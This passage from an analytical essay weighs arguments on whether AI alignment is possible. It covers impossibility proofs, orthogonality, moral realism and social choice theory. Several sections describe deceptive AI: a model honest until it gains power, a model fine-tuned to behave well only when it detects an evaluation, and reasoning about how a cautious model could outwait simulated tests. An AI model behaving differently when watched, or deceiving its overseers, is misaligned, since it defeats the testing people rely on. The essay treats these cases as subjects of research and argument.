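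The proof goes wrong in the case of a network that is safe by some margin. Yao argues that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters could use up the margin. But he also assumes that the margin varies continuously, so small enough changes leave most of it intact. Even if there were an unsafe parameter setting arbitrarily close to every safe one, the safe settings could still fill nearly all the space, just as the irrational numbers fill nearly all of the number line.

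He claims that his impossibility results also hold when we tolerate a small rate of error. His proof assumes that every policy that meets this looser standard also meets a stricter one, which is like inferring that everyone who can run a mile in five minutes can run it in four. His own simulation contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below his threshold of 1%. If such policies formed a set of measure zero, as his result implies, the sample should have contained none.

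### Everyone's prohibitions at once

Yao also argues that the definition of safety is unstable, because a behavior counts as unsafe if any stakeholder considers it unsafe. Even if each stakeholder prohibits very little, the prohibitions together could cover everything, and adding one stakeholder could make a safe system count as unsafe.

Different people's prohibitions could together rule out every possible behavior, depending on how much they overlap. Suppose 100 people each prohibit 1% of all possible behaviors. If no two prohibitions overlap, nothing is left. If everyone prohibits the same 1%, 99% is left. If the prohibitions are statistically independent, about 37% is left, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. Yao doesn't show which case is closest to reality.

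Some prohibitions do conflict, as when one relative insists that doctors continue a treatment and another insists that they stop. No machine or doctor can satisfy both. If "safe" means acceptable to everyone, then hospitals, courts and elected governments have never been safe, and the impossibility comes from disagreement between people rather than from AI.

Yao's strangest conclusion is that no AI system can count as safety-critical. He reasons that safety-critical engineering requires a complete list of the ways a system can fail, and that people use AI precisely where nobody can write such a list. But engineers ordinarily call a system safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people, so the software that steers a driverless car is safety-critical however little anyone understands it. Under Yao's definition, the conclusion means only that we don't have a complete list of failures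 for systems whose failures we can't list.

Yao's favorite example of good safety engineering, commercial aviation, fails the same test. He praises it for reaching about 99.9999% reliability after a century of learning from fatal crashes. Investigators learned from those crashes partly because engineers hadn't foreseen every way an aircraft could fail.

Yao's argument rests on what he calls the Enumeration Paradox. We use machine learning because we can't write down all the rules for good behavior, but teaching a machine those rules takes comprehensive examples, and he thinks we could produce them only if we already had the complete rules. This confuses recognizing good behavior with listing the rules for it. Most people can tell when a letter of condolence is tactless, though none of them could write a complete definition of tact, so they can supply examples without having the complete rules.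 Whether a machine will generalize correctly from those examples is a serious but separate question.

Yao raises a better practical worry about scale. If a powerful AI makes 1,000 decisions a second and one in a billion is catastrophic, it will cause a catastrophe about every 11.6 days, or 31 a year. The arithmetic is right, but his measure of alignment error counts every input that leads to any harm, so an AI with an error rate of one in a billion might cause 31 catastrophes a year or 31 mild annoyances.

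### When an abrupt change is a catastrophe

Yao's later paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), argues that every useful neural network is dense with catastrophes. In mathematics, a catastrophe is a sudden change in a system's behavior after a small change in its conditions. Yao moves from this meaning to the ordinary one, a disaster, and concludes that perfect alignment is impossible.

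A password check is catastrophic in the technical sense, because changing one character turns "open" into "refuse", and this sensitivity makes it secure. A smoke alarm also changes abruptly, at the point where we want it to. Abrupt changes in a network can be dangerous. Yao points to adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that cause a model to make gross errors. To judge whether an abrupt change is dangerous, we have to look at what changes as well as how suddenly it changes.

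The standard is so strict that Yao's own formula rules out every possible network. He calculates that a safe network could have a complexity of at most about 0.00003, measured in neurons or parameters, and even a network with one neuron exceeds that limit.

### Good behavior until midnight

The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes certainty the standard. He summarizes his argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece from early 2025. Researchers can test a language model in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might face. He asks us to compare two functions that a model might have learned:

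- Tell humans the truth.
- Tell humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie to achieve its own goals.

Both functions fit the same evidence until that moment, so Arvan argues that no research can determine which one the model has learned. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later date. He concludes that alignment is "a fool's errand" and that safe, aligned language models can never be achieved.

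The first function on the list is an honest model. If the evidence can't distinguish it from the second, the model may be honest, and the argument doesn't show that people can't build one. Arvan's example supports only the claim that nobody can be certain from tests that a model is aligned, but he concludes that no model is aligned or ever will be.

He adds that infinitely many misaligned goals fit any set of test results. By his own account, infinitely many aligned goals fit them too, so we can't tell which kind is more likely by counting. The same reasoning applies to people. A pilot who has flown safely for thirty years could still be planning to crash on her last day at work, and most passengers board without proof that she isn't.

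Arvan thinks that "adequately aligned" AI is achievable the way it is with humans, through police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad behavior. He doesn't demand certainty about people, and he accepts that ordinary, imperfect alignment of AI is possible. He disagrees with AI developers about how to achieve it. Whether anyone could police a machine that had gained power over humanity is a separate question.

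### The formal version

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns a similar argument into a theorem and is much more careful about what follows. Let θ be a hypothesis about how a model would behave in every possible situation, and let P_θ be the probabilities of the various test results if θ is true. Then θ is verifiable by a test if

there is no other hypothesis θ′ with P_θ′ = P_θ.

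Santos-Grueiro considers models that can respond to clues that they are being evaluated, such as the style of the questions. A model that is aligned everywhere can then produce the same test results as one that behaves well only when it detects a test. Passing the test rules out models that would fail it, but doesn't distinguish between those that would pass.

This definition of "verifiable" is stricter than safety requires. If two hypotheses differ only in whether the model would use the British or American spelling of a word when writing a letter it wasn't tested on, neither is verifiable under this definition, though nobody needs to tell them apart. Showing that every hypothesis that fits the test results is acceptable would be enough. The theorem still matters because, once models can detect tests, some hypotheses that fit the results may be unacceptable.

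To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when its instructions contained explicit signs of an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the instructions only implied the same purpose. This took only ordinary fine-tuning, without harmful material or unusual capabilities.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that behavior alone can't verify that a model is aligned in all conditions, and that doing so would take other evidence, such as information about the model's internal workings. Unlike Arvan, he doesn't conclude that alignment is impossible or that tests are useless. Tests can expose failures and establish limits on how a model behaves in the conditions tested.

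### What three million clean trials show

Once we give up certainty, we can ask how much a clean test record tells us. Suppose a model fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

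After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials. That would be infeasible for a new aircraft, but developers can copy software. A thousand copies, each completing one trial a second, would finish in 50 minutes. Even the one-in-a-billion standard that Yao thinks society will demand would take about 35 days, if a second were long enough for a meaningful trial and somebody could check the results.

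Arvan's essay answers this well by pointing out that language models have never had real power over humanity, so no test has shown how they would behave if they did. The formula works only if the trials resemble the situations we care about. If a driver slows down whenever she sees a speed camera, we can't learn how fast she drives elsewhere from three million camera readings. Likewise, trials from before a model gains power aren't a random sample of what it will do afterward.

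Simulations can help testers catch a treacherous model that misbehaves only when it believes its power is real. If simulations in which it appears to have taken control fool it 1% of the time, independently on each trial, it has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without misbehaving (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But a more cautious model could wait for something that testers can't fake, so simulations help less than this calculation suggests. The danger Arvan describes is therefore real, and it would remain even if everyone stopped asking for certainty.

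### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside a model could help distinguish Arvan's two functions because they need different mechanisms. A model that waits until it gains power must have some way of detecting when it has. In a short conventional program, an inspector could read the code and see whether it contains such a check. Arvan is therefore wrong that no research of any kind could distinguish the two functions, but a language model with billions of parameters is far harder to read.

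He is skeptical of attempts to do so, and in his essay he dismisses the AI company Anthropic's claim to have mapped the mind of a language model by isolating millions of concepts in it. He argues that a model may always learn misaligned concepts later, perhaps just as it gains power. If so, developers would have to keep inspecting a model for as long as it can learn, rather than only once before release.

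## Two meanings of "intelligence"

Arvan's second function describes a machine clever enough to gain power over humanity and determined to lie to it. Whether such a machine is possible depends partly on what "intelligent" means. A brilliant machine with terrible aims may be a contradiction if intelligence includes good judgment about what to aim for, but it seems easily possible if intelligence means only skill at achieving whatever aims one has.

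### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claim that the standard argument for fearing superintelligence uses both meanings. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, such as a risk of extinction.

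The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom introduced in 2012. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

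Müller and Cannon accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, they take it to mean general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it, and includes the ability to step back from a goal and ask whether it is worth having. In the second, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal, which is roughly how Bostrom describes it when he presents the thesis. The argument would then be invalid even though its premises are true. They add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the thesis would hold only for that part, while the dangerous machine has general intelligence.

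They try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout. If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, they find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as pointless and stop, so a machine far more intelligent than people should be able to do the same.

If both premises use instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous. AlphaZero is superhuman at chess and threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. They discuss a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in which a chess computer realizes that it would play better with more computing power and can't play at all if someone turns it off. It might even conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to keep winning. Such a computer reasons about more than the board.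 Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can think like the general couldn't also realize that some things matter more than chess.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal or other, and he includes thinking about goals. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a superintelligence might keep pursuing a bad goal, and he takes each in turn:

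- **It can't reflect on its goals.** Häggström rules this out, because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever people can.
- **It can reflect but doesn't.** He expects that it sometimes would, though how often may depend on its design.
- **It reflects but doesn't revise its goals.** He expects this in nearly every case.
- **It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.** He rules this out too, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve.

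To explain the third answer, he imagines a paperclip maximizer considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it judges both goals by how many paperclips would result. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. But it would switch if that led to more paperclips. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine adopts the new goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does.

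Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone is bad. But intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He argues that for a machine that cares only about Go, "killing all humans has negative utility" means that killing them leads to fewer wins, which is false, all else being equal.

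That reading changes the subject. Müller and Cannon weren't talking about lost games, and a machine that understood English would know this. Häggström's next suggestion is better. Suppose the sentence means that killing everyone reduces the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine can agree and carry on, because it cares about Go, not that total.

### Whether one meaning is enough

Häggström's reply has its own definitional problem. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't work out that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips, and then change its goal. Häggström answered that such a machine's goal would never have been to maximize paperclips, only to make them until it found something worthier. By this standard, no machine's behavior could count against the claim that machines keep their final goals, because dropping a goal for a better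 one would show that the goal wasn't final. Häggström concedes that his answer is slightly circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

The case against Müller and Cannon doesn't depend on that answer. They say that the orthogonality thesis, read in the general sense, denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. But the thesis is about which goals an agent has, not whether it can examine them. Someone who thinks hard about a cruel ambition and keeps it is evidence for the thesis. People who reflect and improve show that a general intelligence can do so, but refuting the thesis would take an argument that every sufficiently intelligent agent must.

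Their point about chess can also be answered. Legg and Hutter's measure, which they cite as an example of the instrumental notion, scores an agent across a wide range of environments. AlphaZero scores badly because it can only play board games. A machine with a very high score would need to understand people, electricity and its own off switch, so it could be dangerous without a second kind of intelligence.

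Both premises can therefore use "intelligence" to mean ability across a very wide range of tasks, including thinking about goals. The orthogonality thesis is then plausible but unproved, because it depends on whether such thinking must lead every agent to the same conclusion. Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in "virtually all" domains, so it even allows for a superintelligence that can't examine its own aims, a possibility Häggström was too quick to rule out.

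The argument is weaker in other places. The first premise, that the machine would be out of control, is only asserted. It doesn't follow from either meaning of intelligence, any more than Rudnick's fifth step followed from his. The second premise is that an intelligent machine could have bad goals, but we can't infer from this how likely it is to have them, just as we can't infer how many adults are poisoners from the fact that any adult could be one.

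Häggström bridges the gap by defining a risk as a nonzero probability. Since nobody can be certain that morality would restrain a superintelligence, he concludes that the risk is real. But almost anything poses an existential risk by that definition. He stresses that he doesn't mean a tiny probability, and puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. That estimate needs evidence about what people are likely to build, and he says he gives that evidence in a book.

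Müller and Cannon don't conclude that AI is safe. They think a highly capable instrumental system could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they admit that the argument they criticize may be sound.

### Would knowing right from wrong be enough?

Some people hope that intelligence itself will make a superintelligence good. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) argues against this view, but in a summary for general readers, Dung first explains its appeal. Clever people tend to reason and learn better, which should include moral reasoning. Very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, for example, though Dung names Werner Heisenberg as a striking exception. One exception refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good conduct, and a tendency among humans may not extend to machines with a different origin.

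A stronger version of the hope combines three claims:

1. There are moral truths, whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Knowing them would move it to act accordingly.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but accepts that, if true, it would defeat most of his reasoning about the paperclip maximizer. Even then, people might not survive. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this might convert all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be a human brain.

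No definition of intelligence can establish the first claim, because even a perfect reasoner won't find moral truths if there are none. A definition can partly support the second. If people can discover moral truths by reasoning, a machine that far surpasses them at reasoning should discover more. But the definition doesn't establish that anyone can discover moral truths, and "virtually all domains" may not include ethics.

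The third claim is a version of moral internalism, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. The standard counterexample is the amoralist, such as a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but feels no inclination to behave well. As Dung explains, strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they make genuine moral judgments. Likewise, they can accept that a superintelligence might say "killing is wrong" and then kill everyone to make paperclips, because they would say it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

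This makes it hard to get both the second and third claims from definitions. If moral knowledge means answering moral questions correctly, superior reasoning may provide it, but the motivation is missing. The third claim is true by definition if moral knowledge includes the motivation, but then superior reasoning no longer guarantees that the machine has it.

Many internalists hold weaker views, on which moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and other motives can override them. These views offer even less protection. Still, the three claims aren't eccentric. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethics specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes,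 realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Another argument is that moral and other abilities develop together. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that a system may be unable to learn to respond well to facts in general without also learning to respond to ethically relevant ones, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. This is an empirical hypothesis, so it doesn't depend on a definition. Dung replies that the system might understand morality perfectly and still not care about it.

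Dung also offers evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to maximize a numerical reward. They can train a system to pursue almost any reward skilfully, even a pointless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collected more reward than playing as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could use an equally wide range of rewards to train systems with much broader abilities. If they couldn't, high intelligence might restrict a system's goals.

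Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways in which intelligence might lead to benevolence. A machine might find good behavior useful for its other goals, it might keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for it.

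### Ethics from coherence

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a more original argument for optimism. He starts from the difficulty of telling a machine what a paperclip is, rather than from moral truths. Do staples count? Does a clip 20 nanometres long count, or one that nobody could ever use because all the paper has become paperclips? Nobody could program every answer in advance, so the machine has to learn its final goal.

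But learning seems to require a standard of correctness, and that standard would then be the machine's real final goal. Petersen proposes using coherence, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide learning without being a goal itself. The machine adjusts its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together.

Petersen then extends coherence over time, so that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who doesn't care about any pain she will feel on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anesthetic, and because she knows she will be horrified that day, she hires thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks she is so divided that she hardly counts as one agent.

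Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there may be no sharp line between its future self and a descendant, or between its past self and an ancestor. Petersen concludes that a paperclip maximizer would regard its designers' goals as relevant to its own and would realize that they wanted useful paperclips. Because its designers inherited goals from other people, the machine would end up looking for a coherent combination of everyone's goals, which Petersen says "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

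The step from future selves to designers is the least convincing. People often know exactly what their parents wanted for them and choose something else without being incoherent. A machine could study its designers' intentions in detail without adopting them. Petersen also concedes, following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximize suffering, so the argument can't rest on coherence alone.

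The last step comes close to defining ethics as combining everyone's goals. Not every view of ethics accepts this, since some people's goals are cruel and others concern people who don't exist yet. Petersen acknowledges that the argument may fail for goals simple enough to program, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. Six independent steps, each with a probability of 82%, would give the same figure.

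### Good by name

A writer can also make superintelligence benevolent by definition. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), the chief executive of Microsoft AI, uses "humanist superintelligence" to mean very advanced AI that "always" works for people and humanity. He writes that it will keep humanity "in the driving seat, always". If that is part of the definition, a humanist superintelligence can't turn against people. But the label doesn't prevent an actual AI from doing so, just as calling a bridge safe doesn't keep it standing.

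Suleyman acknowledges this in the same essay, saying that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter than us. Elsewhere he defines humanist superintelligence as AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". A system can meet this second definition and still do harm, because designers sometimes fail. The first definition requires actual results, so nobody could know that a system met it until the system had stopped operating for good.

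Journalists can easily strengthen such claims. The Week's *Microsoft pursues digital intelligence ‘aligned to human values’ in shift from OpenAI* quotes Suleyman's aim of building systems "aligned to human values by default" and his remark that such systems are "not designed to exceed and escape human control". The magazine added the words "by definition" to join the two quotations.

The label also refers to some design choices that outsiders could check. Suleyman wants systems that concentrate on particular fields and have limited autonomy. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that the company intends to put human control ahead of maximum capability. One of Suleyman's examples is a medical system that solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. A system that only diagnoses illness isn't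 a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so showing that it is safe wouldn't show that a general superintelligence could be safe. Microsoft AI released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the draft is 37 pages long and is meant to guide model development from 2027.

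Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, also includes benevolence in the name, but uses it to argue for impossibility. Theologians have long debated whether God can be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. Barta replaces these with properties that a physical machine might have:

1. A godlike superintelligence is as capable, as knowledgeable and as well aligned as possible.
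2. If some gain in capability or knowledge comes at the expense of alignment, no machine can have the maximum of all three.
3. There is at least one such gain.
4. Therefore, no godlike superintelligence exists.

The conclusion follows, but it rules out very little. The fastest possible car is probably not the safest possible car, yet cars can be both fast and safe. Barta compares the limit to the one on heat engines, which are useful even though they can never be 100% efficient. The argument doesn't rule out a machine that stops slightly short of the maximum in each respect, which could still be an aligned superintelligence in the ordinary sense. It also doesn't rule out a supremely capable but badly aligned machine, since that machine isn't "godlike" by definition.

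Barta supports the third premise with speculative scenarios, such as an experiment that would complete the machine's knowledge but destroy the machine. He says we should give each scenario some credence because nobody can strictly disprove it. That shows only that the premise could be true. A superintelligence could also decline to run the experiment.

He then moves from "godlike" to "aligned" superintelligence and demands an airtight proof that the aligned kind is conceptually possible before anyone tries to build superintelligence. This would be a poor safeguard, because a consistent description of an aligned machine would satisfy the demand, and a regulator would learn nothing from it about the actual machine she was assessing.

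### General relative to what?

*The Relativity of AGI* puts the choices behind the word "general" in the open. It writes the claim that a system is an AGI as

AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*).

Here *A* is the agent, *T* is a family of tasks, μ gives the probability of each task, Π scores performance, and *B* limits resources such as computing power, memory and time. The paper rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition because people differ widely and because no standard set of tasks or resources exists for comparing them with machines.

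Suppose a machine scores 99% on office work and 40% on looking after children, and we call it general if its average is at least 90%. If office work makes up nine-tenths of the tasks, the average is 93.1% and the machine qualifies. If the two kinds of work count equally, the average is 69.5% and it doesn't. Two people who disagree about whether this machine is an AGI may agree about everything it can do and differ only about μ, the weighting of the tasks.

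The paper's claim that statements about AGI are undefined without such an index is too strong. The index matters for borderline cases, but a pocket calculator isn't an AGI under any sensible choice of tasks, and people can say so without specifying the tasks.

According to one of the paper's theorems, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system stop being an AGI. How alarming this is depends on how we measure the change. If we measure it by the largest difference in the probability of any set of tasks, a change of 1% can move an average score by at most one percentage point, so the machine that scored 93.1% would still qualify. If we instead measure how much each task has changed, slightly rewording every question counts as a small change, but it could greatly lower the score of a system that is sensitive to wording.

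The indexing also helps in Häggström's dispute with Müller and Cannon. Anyone who thinks general intelligence includes reflecting on goals can add tasks that test this. But each task in the framework comes with its own measure of success, so the agent earns its score by meeting a standard somebody else set. Even a perfect score on essays about which goals are worth having wouldn't show which goals the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a task.

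The framework can also include constraints and limit how often the agent may violate them. If we require that an AGI harm someone in at most one task in a thousand, then by definition no AGI exceeds that rate on those tasks. This builds safety into the definition, as "humanist superintelligence" does, but the tolerance and the tasks it covers are explicit, and testers can measure whether a system meets it.

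People still have to choose the tasks, the weights, the pass mark and the budget. A company eager to announce an AGI could give most of the weight to tasks its model does well, and a skeptic could add a new task whenever a model mastered the old ones. The framework doesn't determine how much caring for a child should count compared with filing a tax return.

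## Whether a "best outcome" exists

Defining an aligned machine as one that brings about the best outcome, as Roko did in his lookup-table proof, assumes that people can weigh everything they care about and arrive at a single ranking. The difficulty of doing so already appears on a small scale in deciding how much caring for a child should count against filing a tax return. There may be no best outcome, just as there is no greatest prime.

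### What "best" presupposes

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. We can look for the best by making the first one champion, comparing it with each of the others in turn, and replacing it whenever a challenger is better. This method is certain to work if the ranking has two properties:

- **Completeness:** of any two outcomes, at least one is as good as the other. Otherwise some comparisons have no result.
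- **Transitivity:** if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. This guarantees that the last champion is as good as the outcomes that earlier champions beat, although it never faced them.

Without completeness, there may be no best outcome, only several that nothing beats. For example, someone may be unable to compare life as a monk with life as a surgeon. Ties are less serious, since they only require us to say "a best outcome" instead of "the best outcome".

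Roko's limit on the number of outcomes rules out an endless series of better and better outcomes, but it doesn't establish that they have a complete and transitive ranking.

### Three voters and a valley

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a group can lack such a ranking even if every member has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the simplest case, with three voters and three alternatives. Suppose the voters are telling a machine what to do with a valley:

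| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve | Farm | Town |
| 2 | Farm | Town | Reserve |
| 3 | Town | Reserve | Farm |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer the reserve to the farm, voters 1 and 2 prefer the farm to the town, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the town to the reserve. So whichever option the machine chooses, a two-to-one majority would prefer another.

The champion method still produces a winner here, but the winner depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. If the reserve faces the farm first, the reserve wins and then loses to the town. If the farm faces the town first, the farm wins and then loses to the reserve.

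Such cycles seem to be rare in real elections. Three voters who ranked three options at random would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or about 6%. With random rankings, though, the chance that some option beats all the others shrinks as the number of options grows, and a superintelligence would have a great many options.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every procedure that turns individual rankings into a social one, and set five conditions:

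- **Unrestricted domain:** the procedure handles any combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so does the social ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the social ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how people rank those two.

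If there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people greater than one, no procedure meets all five.

Many procedures meet four of the conditions. The Borda count gives each option two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. In the valley, every option gets three points, so there are three best outcomes.

The Borda count breaks the last condition. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins by seven points to A's six. If the two people now move C from second place to last, A wins by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

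This matters for existing AI. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses, using a reward model that learns to predict which response people will prefer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the standard method ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. Where people disagree, developers who may think they are only estimating what people want are also applying a voting rule.

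Under that rule, near-copies can change the winner. In the example with five people, A would beat B by three votes to two if they were the only responses. Adding C, which could be a clumsier paraphrase of B, makes B win. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but someone still has to decide which responses count as close.

Arrow's theorem depends on using rankings alone. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If we can compare how strongly people feel, we can add up their scores and always get a complete and transitive ranking, but we then have to justify adding. Suppose one response gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but if we multiply utilities instead, the first response wins, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.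 A best outcome exists under either rule, but which outcome is best can depend on the rule.

### Populations that go round in a circle

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks AI systems may be able to avoid Arrow's theorem. One of his reasons is that the theorem assumes we can't compare different people's preferences, which is correct. He also attributes the theorem to a need for "incentive compatibility", meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, but Arrow's conditions don't include this.

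He is more worried by population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them. There, one person's own principles can conflict with each other. One of the theorems he reports is by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Let 100 stand for a very happy life, and let 1, 2 and 3 stand for lives barely worth living.

1. Some population in which everyone is at 100 is at least as good as any population, however large, of lives barely worth living. Call it P.
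2. Raising everyone in P to 101 and adding people at 1 doesn't make things worse. Call the result Q.
3. If the added group is large enough, a population of the same size as Q with everyone at 2 is at least as good as Q, because it is equal. Call it R.
4. Raising everyone in R to 3 makes things better. Call the result S.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that S is better than P, but step 1 implies that P is at least as good as S. Therefore, no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four principles.

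Some philosophers respond by giving up the first principle and accepting what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such answer into a machine while people disagree so much. He adds that learning the ranking from human feedback wouldn't help, because the supervisors' choices would contain the same conflict.

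He proposes that machines making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives. One way to do this is to use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that such a ranking must leave at least two adjacent pairs in the cycle unranked, because if there were only one, transitivity along the others would rank it in the wrong direction.

The other way is to assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the *n* principles in a cycle, so

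P(principle 1 fails) + … + P(principle *n* fails) ≥ 1,

and at least one principle must fail with a probability of 1/*n* or more. For the four principles above, that is 25%. The three voters in the valley reach the limit exactly. If we pick one voter at random and use that voter's ranking, each of the three majority preferences has a one-in-three chance of failing.

A machine with uncertain objectives still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equal, or do research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal. Halpern and colleagues describe a principled way to choose at random, called a maximal lottery, which is a lottery over outcomes that no other lottery beats in an average majority vote. In the valley, it gives each option a one-in-three chance. A best lottery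 can therefore exist where there is no best outcome.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and the conjecture looks optimistic, because a machine unsure whether to make paperclips or staples could use all the steel either way.

### An impossible machine or an impossible definition

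These theorems show that no ranking satisfies every listed condition. If "aligned" means "acts on a ranking that satisfies them all", then no machine is aligned, and neither is any government or hospital. This definition requires something logically impossible, like a greatest prime, so we learn nothing about a machine from its failure to meet it.

People can agree on a lot without agreeing on a full ranking. Suppose the machine has a fourth option, which is to flood the valley and drown all three voters, and each of them ranks this last. The cycle among the other options remains, but all three voters prefer any of those options to the flood. A machine that reliably avoids the flood does something they all want, and the lack of a best outcome doesn't prevent anyone from building it.

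A commenter on Roko's proof objected that human preferences are incoherent and may have no universal resolution. Roko replied that this wasn't a problem with alignment, which only transmits a preference ordering into actions, and that if people have no coherent ordering to transmit, that is their problem. The commenter answered that the term "alignment problem" means nothing until the incoherence is resolved. Roko responded that an alignment problem can exist without any human preferences, and gave the example of the "two strawberries problem", in which someone must get a powerful machine to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without doing anything disastrous.

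Roko is right that getting a machine to pursue a given goal is a separate and hard task. But his proof can't leave the ranking to somebody else, because it relies on some outcome being the best. If the ranking is cyclic, no outcome is top-ranked, and the lookup table has no entries to copy. The commenter's rejoinder is also a little too strong, because "aligned" still has some content under a partial ranking. It forbids the flood, though it doesn't determine what the machine should build in the valley.

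### A goal that works if the machine is right for it

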